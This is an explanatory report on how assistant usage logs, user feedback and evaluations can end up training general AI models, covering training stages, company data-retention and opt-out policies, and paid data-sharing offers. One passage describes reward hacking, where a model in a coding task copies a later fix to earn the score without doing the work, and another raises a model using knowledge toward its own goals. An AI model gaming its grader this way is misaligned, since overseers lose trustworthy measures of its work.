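# Whether usage data and evaluations from AI assistants end up training general AI models

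## What does it mean for an assistant's data to train a general model?

An AI assistant is a product, such as a forecasting, research or coding tool, that helps a person but leaves the decisions to them. Many assistants run on a general model, which a developer trains for many tasks and offers across many products. The same model may also run autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Using an assistant creates records, and people write tests to measure how good it is. Spillover is the use of one assistant's records or tests to train a general model.

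Suppose an analyst at an insurer asks a forecasting tool how likely a strike is to close a certain port before the end of March. A small company makes the tool, which passes her question to a larger company's general model. The model searches the news, reads a dozen articles and drafts a forecast of 40%, with reasons. The draft misses the fact that the union has already balloted its members. The analyst knows this and raises the figure to 70%, and the port does close in March.

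| What the session leaves | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The prompt | The toolmaker, and the model's developer, whose servers must receive it in order to answer |
| The sources read | The toolmaker, in its search logs; the developer too, for any text that the tool pasted into the model's input |
| The draft forecast | The developer, whose servers generate it, and the toolmaker, which displays and stores it |
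| The analyst's correction | The toolmaker alone if she edits the figure on screen; the developer as well if she types a reply that goes back to the model |
| The outcome | Nobody in particular: anyone who kept the question can look it up |

The toolmaker has the most complete record because it can link the question, the draft, the correction and the outcome. The developer receives the requests but may never learn that the analyst disagreed. The contract determines how long each company keeps its data and whether it may train on it.

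### What each stage of training can use

Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every stage of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so it is a good place to look.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. Together with the two shorter stages that follow, it took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the largest Olmo 3 model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from web pages and academic PDFs. Any text can be used, without labels or scores. The news articles that the forecasting tool read could be included, and so could the log of the session, though one log would be a tiny fraction of the total. In the next stage, "midtraining", which used 100 billion tokens, the team deliberately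 added instructions and worked reasoning, which resemble an assistant's sessions much more closely than the pretraining text does.

Supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, also trains the model to predict the next token, but on pairs of a prompt and a response, so that it learns to follow instructions. The analyst's question and her corrected forecast would make one such pair. Users can supply the prompts, but each prompt needs a good response, which can come from elsewhere. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes about 13,000 prompts used to fine-tune InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Some came from users and some from hired labelers, who also wrote the example answers. More recently, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces an Olmo 3 fine-tuning mix in which 302,406 of some 2.1 million examples come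 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Preference training needs two answers to the same question and a verdict on which is better. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the company trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and training lowers

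$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The further the preferred response scores above its rival, the smaller the loss. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs themselves and skips the reward model. The analyst produced a pair without meaning to: her version and the draft she rejected. But a developer can also take the question and ignore the user's opinion altogether. WildChat supplied 40,701 of the 200,000 prompts in one Olmo 3 preference set, and for these the team had a strong model write the better answer and a much weaker one write the worse.

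Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a question and some means of scoring whatever the model produces; nobody has to supply a good answer in advance. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 user prompts here, with no human labels on them, and let the reward model do the scoring. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared answers to mathematical problems with a reference answer, ran code against tests, and had another language model rate open-ended chat. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt counts for as much as it beats the average of its group:

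$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

The port question works well for this once March has passed. Suppose a model makes two attempts, forecasting 40% and 70%, and the reward is minus the Brier score. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The port closed, so the rewards are −0.36 and −0.09, the mean is −0.225, and the advantages are −0.135 and +0.135. Training makes the reasoning that led to 70% more likely and the reasoning that led to 40% less likely.

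### Logs, feedback and tests

Most simply, a developer can train a model on logs of what people asked and sometimes what the assistant replied. OpenAI collected its InstructGPT prompts mainly from customers who were trying early versions in the Playground, a web page for testing its models. A recurring notice there told them that their data could be used to train further models. OpenAI excluded data from customers who were running the models inside their own products, so the analyst's question would not have been included.

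Feedback adds a judgement of the reply. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs up. Implicit feedback is a signal in the user's behaviour, such as rephrasing a request or keeping a suggested edit. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that shows a model the user's next message and checks which words of the original reply then become less likely. In one example, a user wanted a bare yes or no, got a full sentence and complained. The complaint makes the extra words less likely, so training lowers their probability. The WildChat replies in the paper's data came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, while the trained models were from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, so complaints from users of one company's models improved models built by other organisations.

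Tests can become training data even when no user is involved. For example, if someone writes five hundred forecasting questions to find out which tool is best, a developer who obtains the questions and the scoring rule can train on them. Promises about customer data don't prevent this, because the questions contain no customer data.

In practice the routes can merge. Barber and Denain gathered accounts for the research organisation Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell training tasks. They mention that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can build training tasks from its users' data. A log of a bug that somebody fixed becomes a task when it is paired with a test that passes only if the bug is gone.

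### Why a test with an automatic grader is most of an RL environment

An RL environment, in the broad sense, is a task, the tools and files it needs, and a grader that scores the attempt. The standard coding benchmarks have the same parts: a snapshot of a software project with a failing test, an instruction to fix it, a machine on which the model can edit and run files, and a program that checks whether the test now passes. Developers can use this package to evaluate a model, by running it once and recording the result, or to train one, by running it, say, sixty-four times and using the scores to update the model. Barber and Denain list RL, benchmarking, and fine-tuning on successful attempts as three uses for the same package. An employee of one start-up told them that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

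Some work does remain, because if every attempt at a task gets the same score, every advantage in the formula above is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A benchmark that no model can pass is therefore useless for training until models improve. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This should be less of a problem for forecasting questions, since two forecasts of the same event usually differ by a few points and so get different scores.

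The other difficulty is reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing the task. In coding tasks, for example, a model may look up later versions of the project and copy the fix. Such a flaw is worse in training than in a test, where it only inflates a score, because training reinforces the cheating. The people who build environments told Barber and Denain that closing these gaps takes many rounds of checking. All of this assumes that the grader is a program or a model. Where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with much strategic advice, the grader is still missing, and it is the expensive part.

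### The argument at stake

The worry that a forecasting tool might make general models better comes from an argument about which AI to build first. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for speeding up tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation, on the ground that they help people see dangers coming and act together. It argues that even a lead of a few months could matter if the protective ability arrives before the dangerous one. Forethought calls this approach differential AI development, and its *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* gives "agentic superintelligence" with wide powers in the world as an example of a capability that poses major risks. Tools for human judgement look safer to work on because they help people make better decisions while leaving the decisions to them.

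That works only if one kind of ability can advance ahead of the other. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), contrasts understanding the world (forecasting, policy, strategy) with building new technology (coding, AI research, robots). He suspects the two are separable enough to make this worth trying, because building usually gives quicker, clearer feedback and splits into specialised pieces, while understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields and must deal with political bias. He says each of these contrasts has exceptions.

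Spillover threatens the separation between the forecasting tool and the agent, because both may run on the same underlying model. Yet the advice to toolmakers includes producing the very things that spill over. Forethought urges people to curate specialised datasets and design ways of grading performance, because a good metric allows "rapid, automated learning" and gives developers a target. Finnveden likes automatically generated forecasting questions partly because models can train on them.

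Forethought says in its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that some tools, such as automated negotiators, seem too far from the core of AI progress to speed it up much. Where a tool does have spillover effects, as automating research in one field might, those effects have to be weighed against the benefit of having the tool sooner. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the effects are.

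*This research prioritizes reasoning over military robots*, an older forum discussion about Elicit, a research assistant from the organisation Ought, shows how easily this issue can be overlooked. A commenter says he would feel less safe about a tool for "high quality reasoning" than about a chess robot, and the reply is that the makers can monitor and restrict how people use it. Those controls address misuse by customers, but they don't stop a developer from training another model on what the customers did.

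### What has to be true

For the analyst's session to end up strengthening an autonomous agent, a chain of conditions has to hold.

1. **Someone records the data.** If neither company keeps the session, there is nothing to train on.
2. **The terms permit training.** Strictly, a developer could train in breach of its terms, so permission is better read as evidence of what probably happens than as a cause.
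3. **The developer uses it.** Companies can hold far more data than they care to clean, and a right to train is cheap to reserve.
4. **The use improves the model,** and by more than the developer would have managed anyway. Forethought notes that a push from outside may only displace work that the market would have paid for. If a developer can buy similar forecasting questions, the analyst's contribute little.
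5. **The improvement reaches agents.** An agent that runs on the updated model inherits the change. Whether it then gets better at long tasks is a separate matter, since a model can learn to write tidier replies and be no better at finishing a week's work.

People on both sides tend to infer the last condition from an early one. For ordinary chat, OpenAI says that many of the conditions are met. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, tells users that ChatGPT improves through further training on their conversations unless they opt out, and that shared content helps OpenAI's models' "general capabilities and safety". It gives no measurements and does not claim that the conversations improve agents. OpenAI excludes business and API data by default, and that would include data from the analyst's tool. A published forecasting test has fewer conditions to meet,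 because it needs no recorded session or customer consent.

Spillover might also be beneficial. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If training on resolved questions made a general model better calibrated, an agent running on it might judge more accurately how likely its plan is to fail, and stop to ask before a risky step. Finnveden even suggests that such projects may do best inside the leading AI companies, which comes close to recommending spillover. But better prediction also helps bad plans succeed. He therefore distinguishes the knowledge that developers can draw out of a model for their own purposes from the knowledge that the model could use towards its own goals, and worries about a world in which the model can use more than developers can draw out.

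The effect may depend largely on which records the model is trained on. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* regards forecasting as a fairly safe case, because events settle who was right. It warns that people are poor judges of answers to conceptual questions as they read them, so rewarding the answers they find helpful could favour persuasion over truth. In the port example, the closure shows which forecast was better, while a thumbs up from the analyst in January would have shown only that the draft had convinced her.

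## Which products may train on what their users do?

The answer usually depends on the type of account. OpenAI may train on individuals' data unless they opt out, but it needs businesses to opt in, as well as toolmakers that use its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

Anthropic divides its customers the same way. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let it train on conversations with its assistant, Claude, unless the user opts out. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover API customers, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, makes the same division for its coding assistant, Copilot, in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*.

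For API customers, whether Google and the French developer Mistral may train on their data depends mainly on whether they pay. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* promises not to use paying customers' prompts and responses to improve its products. On the free tier Google may do so, and its *Gemini CLI* notice, written for a coding tool, makes clear that this includes training models. Mistral's free API mode also allows training, according to Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train my artificial intelligence models*. A toolmaker that tests its product with real users on a free tier can therefore give away their questions without actively opting in to sharing. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google extends the paid protection to free use.

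SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the assistant Grok. Its business *Terms of Service* (2026) rule out training, subject to the customer's settings. Under its consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), logged-in users choose whether to allow training, while users who aren't logged in grant the company full rights to train on what they type and on Grok's replies.

| Company and date of terms | Individuals | Business and API | How to change it | Retention | Main exceptions |
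|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (consumer, June 2026; API, November 2026) | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in | Privacy portal or data controls; API sharing settings | API abuse logs: normally up to 30 days; none with approval | Feedback; a separate setting for full coding environments |
| Anthropic (consumer, June 2026; commercial, November 2026) | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in | Privacy settings; opt-in programme for businesses | Consumer chats: up to 5 years with training on, otherwise 30 days | Feedback; consumer chats flagged for safety |
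| Google (API, 2025; coding tools, September 2025) | May train on coding sessions from personal accounts | Paid API: no training. Free API: may train | Turn on billing | Logs paid prompts | In Europe, the paid rule covers free API use |
| SpaceXSI (October 2026) | Logged-in users choose; logged-out use allows training | No training, subject to settings | Account settings | Business content: normally 30 days; an hour at most with zero data retention | Feedback; de-identified data |
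| Mistral AI (April to August 2026) | May train unless the user opts out | Enterprise and paid API: no training by default. Free API: may train | App settings or admin console | Customers can activate zero data retention | Feedback; flagged content; experimental models |
| GitHub Copilot (from 24 April 2026) | May train on Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opts out | No training on Business or Enterprise | Privacy settings | Collection stops when the user opts out | Stored private code is off limits, but code sent to Copilot is not |

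Outsiders often cannot tell how much a company uses these permissions. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked developers for the five largest sources of usage data in their training, and xAI scored zero on that question in the center's *xAI Transparency Report*.

The word "consumer" is also misleading, because the terms depend on the type of account rather than the type of work. A freelance programmer who uses Copilot Pro on a client's project is a consumer. An engineer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from a personal Claude subscription is also a consumer, but becomes a commercial customer when using an API key. Similarly, Google may train on Gemini CLI sessions from a personal Google account, but not on sessions under a paid API or cloud account. Much professional work could therefore be used for training without any of these companies breaking its promise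 to businesses.

### How the defaults changed

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has promised not to use API data to "train or improve" its models unless customers explicitly opt in. It now applies the same default to ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, and to its versions of ChatGPT for universities, teachers and healthcare (OpenAI, 2026).

Terms for individual users have moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's consumer terms of February 2024 promised not to train on users' non-public material unless they sent feedback or their conversations were up for safety review, but the company dropped that promise in August 2025. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets users on the Free, Pro and Max plans allow or refuse training, including on Claude Code sessions from those accounts. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up and could not continue using Claude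 after 8 October 2025 without making it. Anthropic would keep data for five years if the user allowed training, and otherwise for 30 days, as before. The new rule covered "new or resumed" chats and coding sessions, so an old conversation could be used for training if a user who had allowed it resumed that conversation.

Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), writing for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in online services' terms, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users did have to look at the setting, and the contract allows training unless they turn it off. Anthropic said the data would help future Claude models with coding, analysis and reasoning. Those are general skills, though the announcement contains no measurement of how much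 the data helps. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that users could still control whether their data was used for training after a further revision in July 2026.

On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on individual users' Copilot inputs, outputs, code snippets and "associated context" unless they opt out. It kept users opted out if they had already turned off an older setting that let it collect this kind of data for product improvements. The change did not apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise.

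The companies have kept business data out of training by default while expanding their rights to train on everyone else's. The main reason is probably that business customers have secrets to protect and can spend their money elsewhere.

Opting out later has different effects at different companies. OpenAI stops training on new conversations. Anthropic also leaves earlier chats out of future training, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, but it doesn't remove them from training runs already in progress or from finished models. GitHub stops collecting data from the moment of the opt-out.

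### What opting out does not cover

The most common exception is feedback. If the analyst has opted out on her personal account but clicks thumbs down on the 40% draft, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including whatever she told the model about the union ballot. Anthropic and Mistral make the same exception. At Mistral it applies on every plan, so a business that has paid for exclusion can still lose it for any conversation in which a user gives feedback.

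A similar exception applies to Anthropic's business customers. The commercial terms allow the company to use feedback, and the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that reporting feedback or a bug may let the company train on the customer's chats and coding sessions. These policies make no such exception for implicit feedback. If a user who has opted out rephrases a question, the opt-out covers the new wording as it would any other message.

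Safety review is the next exception, and its scope varies. In 2024 Anthropic could train on flagged consumer conversations to build models for its trust and safety team. Its current consumer terms also let it use them to "advance our safety research", a wider purpose that might involve general models as well as filters. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* still gives models for the safety team as its example. Mistral's consumer terms are broader, allowing it to use flagged material to improve its products as well as to enforce its rules, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Safety flags probably affect few forecasting questions, but a tool for assessing biological or cyber threats might trigger many.

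Mistral also makes an exception for its experimental "Labs" models. According to ConductAtlas, business customers who use one allow Mistral to train on what they send and receive, regardless of their choices for other products, unless they have activated zero data retention.

OpenAI has a separate control for training on "full environments" in Codex, its coding tool. Opting out in ChatGPT or the privacy portal doesn't change it. A full environment presumably includes the project files Codex is working on as well as the conversation with the user. If so, it is close to a ready-made RL environment. Of the settings described here, this one may matter most for agents, and a user could easily miss it.

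GitHub does not train on code stored in a private repository, but it may train on any of that code that Copilot uses as context for a suggestion, because GitHub counts it as an input. For an active user, the share of the project that GitHub may not train on could shrink over time as Copilot reads more of it.

Anthropic similarly excludes the raw content of connected services, such as a linked Google Drive, except for anything the user copies into the chat. It does include data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's web browser. Mistral AI counts any document a user uploads as input, so it may also train on documents from individuals who haven't opted out.

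### What "improve our services" can mean

Many companies reserve a right to "improve" their services, and the word does not always include training. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to use people's material to improve its services but promised in the next sentence not to train on most of it. Improvement there must have meant something narrower, such as learning where the assistant fails or which features people use. SpaceXSI's consumer terms list data analysis, market research and the development of new features as examples of improvement. Google expressly counts model training as improving its products, so its promise not to improve products with paid prompts covers training as well as other kinds of improvement. OpenAI's promise to API customers names both training and improvement.

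The narrower uses can still improve a general model. Suppose a developer reads a few hundred forecasting sessions and notices that the model keeps overlooking recent news, as it did with the union ballot. The developer could then hire experts to write practice questions that target this weakness. It would have used the sessions to choose what to train on, but no user's words would enter the training data, so it would not break a promise not to train on them. Only a promise that covers improving models as well as training them would rule this out.

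SpaceXSI comes close to such a promise for its business customers, since it agrees not to use their content to develop new products or features either. But unless they use zero data retention, it may create and use de-identified data for any lawful purpose, provided that the data contains none of their content. A count of how often users accept an answer might qualify. The company also claims ownership of consumers' "usage data", meaning diagnostic, technical and usage information, and may use it to develop products. A record that someone kept a suggested edit could plausibly count as usage data. If so, the user's choice about training would not cover one of the more useful kinds of implicit feedback.

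De-identification protects the user but does little to limit spillover. Anthropic keeps consumer training data in de-identified form, and GitHub says it de-identifies or aggregates data when possible. But a model learns just as much from an analyst's question about a port strike, with a correction and a known outcome, when the analyst's name is removed.

### Keeping data without training on it

A company can store a conversation for months without training on it. OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and some features keep data longer because they need it to work. OpenAI marks the data from all these features as not used for training. One of them is the service customers use to run their own evaluations. OpenAI stores that data until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has zero data retention elsewhere. A toolmaker who uploads five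 hundred private forecasting questions there therefore leaves a copy with OpenAI, though OpenAI says it won't train on them.

Zero data retention is stronger, because a developer can't later train on data it no longer has. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for it and reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* set a minimum retention period of 30 days so that the company could monitor for misuse. Businesses objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A longer retention period is weak evidence that a company intends to train on the data, since it may be keeping the data to monitor for misuse,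 as Anthropic was.

The more user data a company keeps, the more a later change of terms could cover. Anthropic can amend its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, but it states that changes will not apply retroactively, which protects data it already holds.

### Two contracts for one question

The analyst never agrees to the model developer's terms. Her employer has a contract with the toolmaker, and the toolmaker has another with the developer. SpaceXSI states that its business terms create no direct contract with end users. Anthropic's commercial terms count the analyst's question as the toolmaker's "Customer Content", which includes whatever the customer's own users submit. The developer's promise not to train on that content is therefore a promise to the toolmaker.

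The toolmaker can waive that promise. It can switch on data sharing with OpenAI, sometimes in return for free usage. If it builds software with Claude Code, it can share those sessions with Anthropic through the scheme described in *About the Development Partner Program*. The analyst might never see these choices. The second contract is her protection, because a toolmaker that has promised its customers confidentiality would breach it by opting in. Anthropic requires its customers to guarantee that they have the rights needed to submit their users' data, so the toolmaker is responsible for getting permission.

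The toolmaker also has its own copy of the session, which the developer's promise doesn't cover. For example, unless individual Copilot users opt out, GitHub may train its own models on their sessions and share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, which may use it to develop their own AI. The opt-out also applies to data shared with affiliates. GitHub says it will not give inputs or outputs to outside model providers "for their own independent training". Read literally, that would still let a provider tune a model on GitHub's behalf, but not use Copilot sessions to train the next version of its general model.

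A company's "affiliates" depend on who owns it, so they can change when it is sold. When SpaceX bought Cursor, the coding assistant gained a sister company that trains general models. A user who agreed to let a small toolmaker share data with its affiliates might find, after a sale, that they include a major AI developer.

The developer's contract does restrict how the toolmaker may train models. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models with its services, and SpaceXSI forbids them to train any AI system on Grok's outputs, or to let others do so, unless the order allows it. If the forecasting tool ran on Grok, the toolmaker could train on the analyst's question and her figure of 70%, provided that its contract with her employer allowed it, but not on the draft she was correcting. But her correction is hard to separate from that draft, because she may have kept most of the model's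 reasoning and changed one number, and a record of the correction makes little sense without the original text.

Knowing which model a forecasting or research tool runs on therefore tells a customer little about whether their sessions will be used for training. The customer needs to check the toolmaker's own policy for whether it trains on sessions and which affiliates or partners may receive them. They also have to ask the toolmaker whether it uses a free or a paid tier of the model and whether it has opted in to sharing data, because those settings are in the toolmaker's account.

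## What do AI developers offer in exchange for API traffic and evaluations?

Free tokens give a toolmaker a reason to let an AI developer train on its API data. OpenAI began offering them in December 2024 to organisations that shared their inputs and outputs. It planned to end the offer on 30 April 2025, but in *Good News! Extended* it dropped the end date and promised 30 days' notice before any closure. The offer was still running in September 2026.

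### What the free tokens cover

Participants get up to 1 million tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Customers in the lower two of OpenAI's five usage tiers, which depend mainly on past spending, get up to 250,000 and 2.5 million. If the port question uses 20,000 tokens (16,000 for the question and the news articles, and 4,000 for the model's reasoning and answer), the full allowance would cover 50 such questions a day on the larger models and another 500 on the smaller ones.

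Only some organisations qualify. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* gives no criteria, but an organisation's owner can check the settings page for an offer. Organisations without one can still share their data but get nothing for it, as a user of OpenAI's developer forum points out in *Free tokens by helping improve OpenAI models*. Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention cannot share inputs and outputs. Participants also need a positive account balance, so someone who has never paid OpenAI cannot use the offer.

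The newest eligible models in early September were GPT-5.6 Sol in the larger group and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in the smaller one. In June the newest model on OpenAI's list was GPT-5.5, so the company was still adding flagships 18 months after the programme began. The free tokens don't cover fine-tuned models, fine-tuning itself, evaluations or tool use.

When a customer turns on sharing for a project, it shares everything it sends from that project, including requests that OpenAI charges for. A toolmaker that uses 3 million tokens a day on the larger models would share all 3 million and get at most 1 million free. If its product uses OpenAI's web search, it would share those sessions too, even though the free-token offer excludes tool use. Such sessions look more like an agent's work than plain chat does.

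OpenAI says it will use what customers share to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and "inform future evaluation and training of models". This could mean either training on the prompts or reading them to decide what to train on next. An earlier, undated opt-in form was more direct. In it, OpenAI told API customers that sharing data would make its models better at their specific problem and would also improve the models' "general capabilities and safety", a phrase it also uses about ChatGPT conversations. The form presented this general improvement as a benefit of sharing and offered no tokens in return. It is good evidence of what OpenAI intended, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

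### Sharing evaluations

OpenAI makes a separate offer for evaluations, with its own switch in the settings. Customers who share their evaluation data get up to seven free evaluation runs a week. Customers who share data from a reinforcement fine-tuning job, which uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to their own task, pay less to use the resulting model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a fine-tuned version of its o4-mini model at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens with data sharing, and at twice those prices without it.

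OpenAI describes an evaluation on the platform as consisting of test data, prompts, the models to test and criteria for scoring their outputs. Ordinary traffic lacks the scoring criteria. When the analyst asks about the port, only her question is new to OpenAI, since its own model wrote the answer. A toolmaker's five hundred resolved questions come with a way to score any answer, including answers from future models. OpenAI could reuse the questions for years, while a log of one old model's forecasts would soon be out of date.

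Customers also do some of the work of selecting useful tasks, because they tend to write tests for things that matter to them and that models get wrong. The results of each run show how hard the questions are. A reinforcement fine-tuning job is even more useful, because it shows whether a model improves when trained on the task.

Many customers' tests, though, must be of little use to anyone else. A company may only want to check that its chatbot stays polite or puts dates in the right format. Its grader may be another model with vague instructions, which would provide a poor training signal. The sharing terms allow OpenAI to use these tests in training, but they don't show that it has turned any of them into an RL task.

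The seven free runs could save a customer $504 a week, assuming that the offer covers the model's tokens and has no size limit. Each run of five hundred questions on GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20,000 tokens a question, would cost $72 at September's prices. OpenAI learns much less from the seventh run than from the first, since the questions are the same. The fine-tuning discount was a better way to buy good data, because it was worth more to customers who used the resulting model heavily, and they would do so only if the training had worked. OpenAI therefore gave the most for tasks and graders that had improved a model.

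Both parts of this offer are ending. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its evaluation platform, and the shutdown is scheduled for 30 November. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the fine-tuned o4-mini was due to shut down on 23 October. By 21 November, OpenAI's price list no longer included that model or any other with a data-sharing discount. Existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027.

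OpenAI suggests that customers move their tests to Promptfoo, an open-source program they can run on their own computers. Customers can then keep the scoring criteria to themselves, though the questions still go to whichever model is being tested. OpenAI's closure of its evaluation platform is some evidence that customers' tests are not especially valuable to it, since it would have had a good reason to keep the platform open if those tests had been a major source of training tasks.

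### What xAI and Google have offered

xAI, now SpaceXSI, used to give $150 a month in API credits to teams that shared their API requests. A team had to be in an eligible country and to have spent at least $5 already. Under xAI's *Free Credits Program*, a team that had opted in could not opt out again, whereas OpenAI's customers can leave whenever they like. A company could limit the damage by setting up a second team for anything it wanted to keep private.

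The offer has probably ended. Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits* (2026), from a small site that tracks free API offers, dates its end to May 2025 and advises developers to rely on the credits only if they still appear in their own account. The source is weak, but the credits on offer in 2026 are instead a reward for buying access to the API of X, the social network, which gives developers up to 20% of that spending back as xAI credits.

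Google still offers a free tier and, according to its price table, still uses free traffic, but not paid traffic, to improve its products. Unlike the other two offers, the free tier is open to developers who have never paid anything. It covers the Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, within rate limits, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). A toolmaker that starts paying gets higher limits and Google's most advanced models, along with the promise that Google won't use its traffic to improve products. A successful tool will therefore usually outgrow the free tier and stop supplying data, whereas OpenAI's programme can keep collecting traffic from a tool as it grows.

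### What a month of free tokens is worth

The value of OpenAI's allowance depends on which models the customer uses and on the mix of input and output, because output costs several times as much. The figures below assume 30 days of full use and the same mix as the port question, with 80% input and 20% output. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the calculation is

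$$24 \times \$4 + 6 \times \$20 = \$216.$$

Terra costs $2 and $12, and Luna $0.20 and $1.20.

| Models and tier | Larger-model allowance | Smaller-model allowance | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Terra, higher tiers | $216 | $1,200 | $1,416 |
| Sol and Luna, higher tiers | $216 | $120 | $336 |
| Sol and Terra, lower tiers | $54 | $300 | $354 |
| Sol and Luna, lower tiers | $54 | $30 | $84 |

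A different mix of input and output tokens would change these values considerably. In *Anyone getting underbilled for 3.6 terra?*, a solo developer on OpenAI's forum reports using 2.1 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens on Terra, or about 56% input. At that ratio, the first row would come to about $2,250. Sol's current price is also promotional and ends on 30 November 2026. At its earlier price of $5 and $30, given in the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, the larger-model allowance would be worth $300.

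Few customers would get the full amount. The count resets at midnight UTC, so tokens left unused that day are lost, and OpenAI charges in full for any request that would take the day's total over the limit. The allowance also loses value as newer models get cheaper. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra, so a customer could buy the same number of tokens on those models for $648.

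These are customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs are probably much lower. It sells the same models at half price to customers who can wait for their answers, which suggests that even the $1,416 month costs it less than about $700. That is roughly the most it gives up for one participant. The total depends on how many organisations take part, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

None of these figures measures the value of the data alone, because free tokens also attract customers. In late 2024, xAI gave developers $25 a month in credits, which VentureBeat's *xAI woos developers with $25/month worth of API credits* presented as part of a contest to attract them. Google gives free tokens even in Europe, where it promises not to use the data to improve its products, so it must be getting something else out of the free tier. Participants in OpenAI's programme need money in their accounts and pay for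 whatever they use above the limit, so the programme could bring in revenue even if the data were worthless.

The size of the payment may also reflect businesses' reluctance to share their data more than how useful that data is. OpenAI pays consumers nothing because it doesn't need them to opt in, but it does need API customers to opt in, and most would have no reason to do so without a reward.

OpenAI offers the same terms for an expert's forecast as for a thousand near-identical product descriptions, so it apparently isn't trying to get particular content. The offer also has a daily limit, which OpenAI would have little reason to set if each extra token from the same customer were worth more than it cost to serve. OpenAI may prefer some traffic from many customers to a great deal from a few, though the limit might just be a way to control the budget.

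### Who accepts, and whose data they share

The offer appeals most to people with small budgets. A company that spends $100,000 a month on the API would hardly notice a saving of $1,416, and its lawyers would probably object to the sharing. For someone working alone, the free tokens might cover everything. The solo developer with the Terra bill paid almost nothing for about $20 worth of tokens. He had opted in to sharing but seems not to have realised that free tokens came with it. Graham Space's *Unlock FREE Daily GPT-5 Tokens*, a personal blog post, recommends the offer to people building their own projects, saying they can get it "just by clicking a button".

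Academic researchers and non-profit toolmakers are in a similar position. This matters for the argument about which AI to build first, because small grant-funded groups may well build many of the forecasting and fact-checking tools that Forethought wants. These groups also have the most to gain from free tokens. A researcher comparing models on five hundred forecasting questions would use 10 million tokens, which is one day's free allowance on the smaller models. If she sends the questions with her own script, they count as ordinary traffic and qualify for the free tokens. OpenAI gets no grader from her, but it hardly needs one for forecasting because it can look up what happened.

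A researcher can decide whether to share her own questions, but a toolmaker who opts in is mostly sharing other people's. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the toolmaker would save about 14 cents on the analyst's port question, and OpenAI may train on the analyst's prompt. WildChat also offered free access to a chatbot, but to the people whose conversations it collected.

A toolmaker that shares data with OpenAI confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to use the data, and OpenAI asks it not to include anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. The toolmaker can't guarantee that text typed by its users meets these conditions. The analyst might mention what a union official told her in confidence, and no filter would reliably recognise it as a secret. The news articles that the tool pastes into the prompt belong to their publishers, who haven't agreed to let OpenAI use them.

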